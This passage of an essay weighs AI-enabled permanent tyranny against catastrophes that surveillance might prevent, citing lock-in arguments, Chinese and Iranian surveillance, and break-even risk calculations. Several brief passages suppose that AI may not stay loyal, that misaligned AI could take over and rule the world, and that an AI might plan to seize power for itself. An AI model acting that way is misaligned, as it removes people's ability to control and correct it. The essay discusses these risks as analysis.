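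Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That is about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for the whole world, which is several times the size of the world economy. But they report that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, the annual cost per person would be about $290 at the fastest rate, roughly twice Bostrom's figure for his Panopticon, and over $14,000 at the slowest.

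They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people this closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or settling parts of space outside its control.

The three researchers are confident that a regime could preserve its goals and prevent rebellion, but less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They think a regime could last for millions of years most easily if it stayed on Earth and accepted complete stagnation. They are also uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralized power.

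They claim only that lock-in would be possible, not that it is likely, that anyone would choose it, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. They say some lock-in could be good, for example if it protected human rights while letting people change everything else by voting. If nobody learns to make AI reliably loyal, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would not return.

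### Would competition keep things changing?

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He says past rulers couldn't stop their societies from changing because leaders died, new generations had new values, natural events intervened and governments couldn't keep track of everything. He thinks technology could greatly reduce all of these obstacles.

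Karnofsky is less sure that technology would end competition between societies, since even a government with total control at home can be attacked from outside. Competition might still end if one country got far enough ahead in AI to dominate the rest, or if defence became much easier than attack. He says he is "far from confident" about any of this. But a world government strong enough to impose Bostrom's system on every country would already have removed much of the competition that Karnofsky thinks might prevent lock-in.

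Such a government would not need perfect control at the start, either. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seven such terms would total 1,270 years, and 27 would total more than a billion. With a 95 percent chance of completing each term, the leaders would have about a 70 percent chance of completing seven and a 25 percent chance of completing 27. No regime has ever managed anything like this, and nothing guarantees that each term could be twice as long as the last.

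Forethought also imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. In another scenario, rulers design the beings who come after them to approve of the regime, so the regime doesn't need to watch anyone. A permanent tyranny might therefore need ubiquitous surveillance only for its first few decades.

### Cameras and camps in China

No existing regime has AI of the kind these arguments assume, but China shows what weaker systems can do. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that face recognition reduces protest there. The study used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. The buyers included city police forces, according to Democracy Digest. The contracts also helped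 AI companies develop better products, which the government could then use for more control.

This is good evidence that face recognition helps the police at the margin, but it doesn't show that the technology can prevent a revolution or keep the government in power longer. The list of protests also came from a database of news reports, which might miss more protests in places where the authorities had tightened control.

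The Chinese government has gone furthest in Xinjiang, a northwestern region where it has used phone tracking, biometric records and AI risk scores against the Uyghur minority. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police documents about the system that combined these records. In one week in June 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

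A system that sends thousands of people to camps in a week because of software alerts must be detaining a great many who threaten nobody. The government accepted those errors, and they have not led to a successful revolt. But the government also relied on a huge number of people. Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 police and security jobs in one year, and officials visited families in their homes. The case therefore shows only what software can do alongside a large and obedient police force.

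China's demands on its minorities have since grown. A law that took effect in July 2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad. That is a prediction, but a government that wants to control what parents tell their children has an obvious reason to want machines that can listen to those conversations.

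### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think predictions of a perfect police state are mistaken. Software that looks for threats needs a threshold for deciding whom to flag. If a ruler sets it low, the police harass many harmless people and make new enemies, but if he sets it high, they miss real opponents. The researchers call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They accept that AI is good at finding a known suspect in a crowd, but think it is far less reliable at picking out unknown dissidents among millions of people.

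They give three reasons why better AI wouldn't solve the problem. Dissidents are so rare that most alarms will be false. People change their behaviour once they learn what gets them flagged, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home. And officials distort the data, hiding trouble when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating it when their superiors demand vigilance.

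Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". China enforced strict Covid controls for nearly three years. In November 2022 people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper, which made it hard to accuse them of saying anything illegal. On December 7 the government dropped many controls, though it still detained some of the protesters.

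This episode supports their argument less than it might seem to. People were angry about the lockdowns themselves, not just about errors in the software that enforced them. The Communist Party also stayed in power, so the abrupt change in policy was a drawback of its system rather than a threat to its survival.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey partly because they think the government sees more than it does. When people see the system fail, or see officials abuse it as happened with Henan's health codes, their fear can turn into anger. A surveillance regime could therefore look most secure shortly before it falls, as in Kuran's model of hidden opinion.

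Fear can also spoil the data that AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The more a government represses people, the less they reveal about what they really think, and the less its software can learn. Using data on censorship in China, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further when people began to say what they meant in a crisis, which is when a ruler most needs the software to work. More data didn't easily fix the problem.

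### Seeing is not enforcing

AI cameras did not prevent mass protests in Iran. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed the cameras to catch women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

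The cameras did not prevent the uprising, which failed because enough armed men were willing to shoot. Lian's (2026) central argument in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* is that however much a ruler can see, he still needs people to use force for him, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

Rulers know this, and some hope AI will help. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes how a ruler could use AI to watch his officials more closely or to replace them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. This suggests officials can defend themselves, at least while the government still needs them.

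Nagawa (2026) is more worried. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, she argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians couldn't see exactly what they were doing, and that AI now lets leaders identify and punish disloyal officials at scale. If she is right, surveillance could weaken the people Lian is counting on to disobey.

Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could do the work of half of officials. Gunitsky thinks replacing officials this way would make rulers dependent on the few engineers who maintain the software. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes overthrew them. During an uprising, the engineers could delay alerts or degrade the camera feeds, and the ruler might not understand the system well enough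 to notice.

Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic switched them off for all its customers until the government lifted the order on June 30. A foreign supplier could check a dictator by cutting off access in this way, but a world government would have no foreign suppliers.

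In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues argue that surveillance has made it much harder for Chinese dissidents to organize anonymously, yet the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests. People still protest about unpaid wages and demolished homes, because censoring a grievance doesn't remove it. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been even more protests without surveillance. They worry most about partly authoritarian countries, which can now buy systems that China took decades to build. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, adds that AI helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide.

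### Would the objections survive stronger AI?

Most of the sceptics' evidence is about governments that use fallible software and human police. Their objections would be much weaker if machines could both watch people and enforce the rules.

| Objection | What it depends on | Would it still hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any threshold causes backlash or blind spots | High error rates, and rulers who fear backlash | Partly, but the errors could be much smaller |
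| People learn to avoid detection | Unwatched places, and software that adapts slowly | Much less under constant monitoring |
| Fear spoils the data | Rulers learning mainly from what people say publicly | Partly, since people can still hide their thoughts |
| Officials send false reports | Human officials | Hardly, if machines do the reporting |
| Police and soldiers may disobey | Human enforcers | No, if loyal machines replace them |
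| Engineers could betray the ruler | Human engineers | Only until AI can maintain itself |
| AI may not stay loyal | Unreliable methods of controlling AI | Yes, but misaligned AI might take over |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a ruler must always choose a threshold, but better software can make the choice matter less. Suppose a system gives everyone a risk score. Loyal people average 0 and opponents average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between the averages flags 16 percent of loyal people and misses 16 percent of opponents. If better software widens the gap between the averages to 6, the halfway threshold misclassifies only about 0.13 percent of each group.

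Software can't pick out future protesters without evidence that distinguishes them from loyal citizens, and people who haven't yet decided to protest may give none. A ruler with machines everywhere could react quickly instead of predicting, and arrest the first few protesters before others joined them. Backlash would also be less dangerous to the ruler if angry people had no way to act.

Human enforcers matter most because their refusal can bring down a ruler even if the rest of the system works. Gunitsky thinks AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who expects it to run itself soon. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, also doubt that AGI would lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

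Even if machines did replace people, they wouldn't have to obey every order. *Law-Following AI* warns that a government staffed by "AI henchmen" would be more prone to tyranny, and proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders. That check would fail once the ruler could retrain the machines or rewrite the law.

### Stopping one attacker and stopping a revolution

The sceptics' arguments offer supporters of ubiquitous surveillance little reassurance, because the weaknesses that protect dissidents would also protect plotters. The plotters Bostrom wants to catch are much rarer than dissidents and have at least as much reason to hide. To catch nearly all of them reliably, a system would have to make very few errors, keep up with people who tried to evade it, and avoid being misled by its own officials. Such a system would have overcome much of what the sceptics think limits a tyrant.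 Finnveden and colleagues add that any civilization might need extensive surveillance to prevent worldwide destruction, so this need wouldn't be unique to a regime that wanted lock-in.

A surveillance system could fail to prevent the catastrophe it was built for and still be good enough to keep a dictator in power. A single missed attacker might end civilization, but a revolution needs large numbers of people, so a ruler can miss many of his opponents and still survive.

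Arresting one person with a virus takes a few police officers, but stopping millions of marchers takes an army. A government could therefore be good at catching lone attackers while still depending on soldiers who might refuse to shoot protesters. Amodei's proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home would help preserve that dependence. A captured government could repeal the ban, but it would still have to build enough machines to replace its soldiers, who might notice in time to object.

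## How should two irreversible outcomes be weighed against each other?

Very few people have put a number on the risk of permanent tyranny. The two best-known estimates, from 80,000 Hours and Caplan, are guesses.

### Two guesses

80,000 Hours multiplies three chances, which cover roughly the next century:

- a 25 percent chance that AI and other technologies make it possible to entrench a regime indefinitely;
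- a 25 percent chance that a leader or group tries to do so;
- a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 0.3 percent. 80,000 Hours is "pretty uncertain" about all three, and errors in them multiply. Doubling each estimate would raise the result to 2.5 percent, and halving each would lower it to 0.04 percent. The second estimate, the chance that somebody tries, looks low, since about half the world's countries are autocracies and any of their rulers might be tempted. If somebody were certain to try, the result would be about 1.25 percent. The third estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist.

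In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He shows no calculation, but he says how learning certain facts about the future would change his estimate.

| What Caplan supposes | His probability |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
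| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

A risk of 0.3 percent a century adds up to about 3 percent over a thousand years, which is close to Caplan's 5 percent, though Caplan's figure also includes tyrannies that eventually collapse. 80,000 Hours cites his figure, so the agreement isn't strong evidence. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird warns that such estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people making them had seen one another's numbers, and he asks readers not to take them "as gospel".

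Caplan calls his estimate guesswork, but he gives numbers because calling two risks "serious" doesn't show which is greater. He wrote for Econlib that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

The 0.3 percent figure may also be out of date. *Extreme power concentration*, a newer guide from 80,000 Hours, ranks the danger that AI will put a handful of people in charge of everything among the world's most pressing problems. It gives no overall probability, and it covers more than totalitarianism.

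### What Caplan's figures can't show

The jump from 0.1 to 25 percent overstates the effect of uniting the world under one government, because a totalitarian regime that conquered everyone else would itself reduce the number of countries to one. The 25 percent therefore includes worlds in which tyranny caused the unification, while the 0.1 percent leaves nearly all of them out. Similarly, people who spent last month in hospital are more likely to die this year than people who didn't, mainly because they were already ill. A world that united peacefully and democratically might face a much lower risk than 25 percent.

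Caplan's figures also fit poorly with his claim a page earlier that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If a single world country has a 25 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and the overall chance is only 5 percent, then the chance of a single world country can't be more than 20 percent. Perhaps he meant a looser world government that left many countries nominally independent. But such a government could also turn totalitarian, which would make the 0.1 percent harder to believe.

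He gives no figure for surveillance. The closest is his figure for genetic screening, which he thinks would slightly reduce the danger if parents controlled it and double the danger if governments did.

### The break-even sum

Even rough guesses are useful for finding out what somebody would have to believe to favour either side. Surveillance lowers existential risk if

c × e > q × v

Here c is the chance of the catastrophes that surveillance targets, e is the share of them it would prevent, q is how much it would raise the chance of lasting tyranny, and v is the share of the future's value that such a tyranny would destroy.

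Suppose c is 1 percent a century, e is 50 percent and v is 0.9. Surveillance would then prevent half a percentage point of risk. Dividing that by 0.9 gives a break-even value for q of about 0.56 percentage points. If surveillance added more than that to the chance of lasting tyranny, it would do more harm than good.

This is nearly twice 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total risk of stable totalitarianism, so surveillance would have to almost triple that risk to cancel out its benefit. It might do so quite easily, because in the organisation's calculation it would only need to raise the chance of success from 5 to 14 percent, and a would-be dictator who took over a working system for watching everyone would already have much of what they needed.

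The break-even point also moves in proportion to c. At a c of 0.01 percent, the superforecasters' figure for extinction from engineered pandemics, surveillance would do more harm than good if it added even a 1 in 18,000 chance of lasting tyranny.

The values of c and q should not be chosen separately, because the same developments could raise both. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June to compare futures with slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow future and 10 percent in the rapid one. If progress was rapid, the median expert also saw about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change would fall far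 short of stable totalitarianism, but the forecasts suggest that rapid progress may increase people's need for protection while making it riskier to trust a government to provide it.

### The same sum over a thousand years

Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, so the benefit of surveillance has to cover the same period. If c stays at 1 percent a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten centuries is 9.6 percent. If surveillance halves the risk in each century, that chance falls to 4.9 percent, a reduction of about 4.7 percentage points.

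Suppose the system required a world government, and Caplan's two figures did measure the effect of creating one. The system would then raise the chance of tyranny by 24.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a loss of about 22 points, nearly five times the benefit. The benefit would equal the loss only if c were about 7.5 percent a century, more than twice Ord's estimate for all engineered pandemics.

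That calculation counts the loss from tyranny even when a catastrophe would have ended civilization first. If Caplan's percentages apply only to worlds that survive, the break-even value of c falls to about 5 percent a century.

There are other reasons to think that 22 points is too high. If surveillance had the same effect as putting genetic screening under government rather than parental control, it would add 7 points of risk instead of 24.9, and c would need to be only about 1.4 percent a century. Some of the risk might also exist without surveillance. Jebari and Adler report that the political scientist Alexander Wendt considers a world state inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. If he is right, surveillance might make unification happen sooner, but the world would end up with one government anyway.

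The comparison also leaves out everything else a world government might prevent, such as war between great powers. Jebari and Adler calculate that Ord's one-in-six risk per century would add up to 84 percent over a thousand years if it never fell. A government that halved the risk in every century would reduce the total to 58 percent, a gain of about 26 points, which is slightly more than the 22-point loss. But nobody knows whether a world government could halve all existential risk, and these gains would come from unification rather than surveillance.

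### How long would the tyranny last?

The value of v depends mostly on whether people could ever escape. If they have a 1 percent chance of escaping in each century, the tyranny will last 100 centuries on average. That is twice as long as recorded history, but only 1 percent of humanity's future if humanity survives for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species.

The table shows how much the chance of escape matters, with the benefit of surveillance fixed at half a percentage point. It assumes that the years under tyranny are worth nothing and that humanity recovers fully afterwards.

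| Chance of escape per century | Average time under tyranny in a million-year future | Share of the future lost (v) | Break-even q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 0.1% | None, since surveillance comes out ahead even if tyranny is certain |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1% | 50 points |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 10% | 5 points |
| 0.01% | 630,000 years | 63% | 0.8 points |
| 0% | 1 million years | 100% | 0.5 points |

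Humanity could never recover from extinction, which is the best argument for treating it as the worse outcome. But the catastrophes that surveillance is meant to prevent should also be judged by whether humanity could recover from them. If a pandemic destroyed civilization and the survivors took 10,000 years to rebuild it, the rebuilding would also take up only 1 percent of a million-year future.

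This way of counting treats the thousand years of oppression in the first row, with billions of victims in every generation, as a loss of one part in a thousand. People who care more about those victims than about the distant future would reject that conclusion, with good reason.

Nobody knows which row is right. Past totalitarian regimes suggest a very high chance of escape, because none has yet lasted a century. Arguments about AI and lock-in suggest it could be close to zero. Using an average escape rate would be misleading, because even a small chance that tyranny would be permanent can decide the answer. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the escape rate is 1 percent a century and a 10 percent chance that escape is impossible. The expected loss is about 11 percent of the future, nearly all of it from the second possibility, and the break-even value of q falls to 4.6 points instead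 of 50.

The length of humanity's future matters too. Jebari and Adler discuss a challenge from the philosopher David Thorstad, who asks why so many writers expect extinction risk to fall sharply after a few dangerous centuries. If it doesn't fall, surviving one catastrophe gives humanity only a short time before the next. With a constant one-in-six risk per century, humanity would last six more centuries on average. A tyranny with a 1 percent chance of escape per century would take up about 95 percent of that time, so v would be 0.95 instead of 0.01. Someone pessimistic about humanity's long-term survival should therefore worry more about tyranny, relative to extinction, than an optimist would.

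### Could it be worse than extinction?

The discussion so far has assumed that the worst a tyranny could do is make the future worthless. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and he quotes a passage from *1984* in which the regime promises "progress towards more pain". 80,000 Hours also thinks stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse.

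If a good future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a future full of lives worse than not existing would be worth less than 0. If it were worth −1, v would be 2 and the break-even value of q would fall from 0.56 to 0.25 points. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao still wanted to live, which is some reason to doubt that tyranny would generally be this bad. A permanent regime might be worse, though, if its rulers enjoyed cruelty.

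A permanent dictatorship might also be milder. Dictators repress people partly because they fear losing power. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler who could never lose it would have no rational reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, and that AI might make everyone rich. It doesn't find these arguments especially convincing, because a ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism, and people willing to seize power may have other bad traits.

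A mild dictatorship could still have a high v, because v measures how much of a good future people would lose, not how much they would suffer. If a ruler made the moral blind spots of one era permanent, people might live comfortably and never discover how much better the world could have been.

### Why precaution favours neither side

According to the precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious threat even before they have proof that it is real. The principle seems to give equally good reasons for and against building a surveillance system, because waiting for proof of a doomsday virus, or for proof that the system would lead to tyranny, could leave it too late to act. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle are paralysing when there are risks on every side, because they forbid every option, including doing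 nothing.

Choosing the option with the least bad worst case doesn't help. A surveillance system could miss an attacker, so extinction is possible with or without it. Permanent tyranny is also possible either way. The two options differ only in how likely each outcome is, and a rule based only on the worst case doesn't take likelihood into account.

Caplan thinks caution should mean doing less. He says the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time. For example, he says many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. But a country that underestimated poverty could change its policies later, which would be impossible after ignoring a threat that killed everyone.

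### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value if people can use the time to learn. Suppose again that surveillance would prevent half a percentage point of existential risk over a century, and that v is 0.9. Suppose also that it would add either 0.1 or 0.9 percentage points to the chance of tyranny, that both seem equally likely, and that ten years of research would show which is right.

The average value of q is 0.5 points, so the expected loss from building now is 0.45 points. The benefit is 0.5 points, so building now is better than never building by 0.05 points.

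Waiting ten years gives up a tenth of the benefit and leaves 0.45 points. If the research shows that q is 0.1, building the system at that point will gain 0.36 points, net of the loss from tyranny. If q is 0.9, the loss from tyranny would be 0.81 points, which exceeds the benefit, so nobody should build it. The average gain from waiting is 0.18 points, more than three times the gain from building at once.

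This result depends on when the danger comes. If four fifths of the century's risk fell in the first ten years, waiting would gain almost nothing and building immediately would be better. It also depends on what researchers could learn while waiting. They could test the software for errors, try safeguards on a small scale and study how officials use weaker systems. But they couldn't observe how often a global surveillance system becomes a permanent tyranny unless someone built such a system.

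Bostrom objects mainly to waiting for a specific threat to appear, because the warning might come only hours ahead. A government could accept his point and still spend ten years on research before deciding on ubiquitous surveillance, provided it thought the danger in those years was low.

### Building early to prevent something worse

Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a crisis. If he is right, waiting could also increase the risk of tyranny. In that case q could be negative, and surveillance would reduce both dangers.

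Suppose there is a 20 percent chance this century that a crisis will lead to a rushed system, and a 10 percent chance that such a system will become a permanent tyranny. The risk of permanent tyranny from a rushed system is then 2 percent. A careful project that always took the rushed system's place would lower that risk if its own chance of becoming a permanent tyranny were below 2 percent.

But a careful project wouldn't prevent the crisis. A frightened government could switch on the system it already had and remove the safeguards, without spending years building a new one. If that happened in half of all crises, and the results were as dangerous as those of a rushed system, the careful project would prevent only 1 percentage point of risk. Its own risk would then have to be below 1 percent.

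The secret-search power that Congress approved within weeks of September 11, 2001 supports Bostrom's premise. Mueller (2005) argues in *Simplicity and Spook* that exaggerating and overreacting to foreign threats has been common since at least 1945, and that overreaction can do damage that terrorists couldn't do on their own. This is a reason to fear a system built in a panic, and also to suspect that people planning one in calm times would exaggerate the threat too.

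Bostrom lists some ways a good project could go wrong. Its design flaws might become visible only after a period of normal operation. Even if it worked perfectly, other governments might copy it without the same democratic safeguards, creating the kind of dangerous systems it was supposed to prevent.

A government could try to get some of the benefit of a standby surveillance system without installing one. It could draft the law in advance, decide who would control the system and publish a design with safeguards. After a disaster, officials would then have a better plan than one they could write in a week. This wouldn't help against a threat that left only hours to respond. But it would add much less risk of tyranny than hardware on standby, because a would-be dictator would still have to build the system before using it to watch anyone.

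Bostrom says the added protection might be worth it even if the surveillance system increased the risk of tyranny overall. That depends on whether the protection outweighs the added risk of tyranny, and he doesn't give numbers for either.

### What if defences came first?

All these calculations compare surveillance with doing nothing about the danger, but people could reduce the danger in other ways first. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "defensive accelerationism", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers or oppressive rulers. 80,000 Hours' examples include encryption, cybersecurity, tools for spotting manipulative content and better protective equipment against pandemics.

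If such defences cut c from 1 percent a century to 0.2 percent, they would prevent 0.8 percentage points of risk without surveillance. Adding surveillance that halved the remaining risk would prevent only another 0.1 points. The break-even value of q would fall from 0.56 to 0.11 points, so a system that was worth building before the defences arrived might not be worth building afterwards. Encryption could also lower q by making people harder to watch.

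80,000 Hours supports careful research into defensive technology but is unsure how much it could achieve. Encryption hides criminals as well as dissidents. Good cybersecurity could help a totalitarian state stop other countries from disrupting dangerous AI projects on its territory. Protective equipment, such as better masks, is a safer choice because it does little to help a dictator control people.

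The narrower measures Bostrom recommends would lower c too. Besides laboratory checks, he suggests that suppliers of biological materials verify their customers' identities and that funders ask whether research might make bioterrorism easier. But if such measures removed most of the known risks, a larger share of the remaining risk would come from unforeseen inventions, which are the main reason to want general surveillance.

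Some measures reduce both dangers. According to 80,000 Hours' newer guide, for example, audits for secret loyalties could also catch an AI system planning to seize power for itself. The organization accepts that concentrating power could make war and the misuse of biological weapons less likely, but denies that people must choose between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. It adds that a struggle for sole power could make rivals take reckless risks.

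### Should anyone do this sum?

Some critics think nobody should make such decisions by multiplying guesses. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that people often can't attach meaningful probabilities to unique events, and that pretending otherwise creates false confidence. They prefer plans that work tolerably well across many possible futures. That approach would probably favour vaccines and air filters over universal surveillance, because they do little harm if the threat never appears.

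Caplan answers that people already compare things they can measure well with things they can't. For example, a scientist would rather lose one IQ point than her "creative spark", although psychologists can measure only the first accurately. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys ways of estimating existential risks, from opinion polls to fault trees, which break a disaster into steps, and finds benefits and limitations in each. Unlike Caplan's 5 percent, 80,000 Hours' calculation resembles a very small fault tree, so readers can at least see which step they disagree with.

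Others object to the values in the sum rather than the probabilities. Choosing v means deciding how bad tyranny is compared with extinction, which is a moral judgment. People who have lived under a dictatorship might choose a very different number from people who have only read about one. *Democratising Risk* argues that an unrepresentative minority has shaped the study of questions that affect everyone.

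A third group would say that constant monitoring violates people's rights even if nobody ever abuses it, so its benefits can't justify it. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known version of this view, treating rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a good result. But Nozick deliberately left open whether people could violate those rights to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction would surely qualify, and so might a tyranny that never ended.
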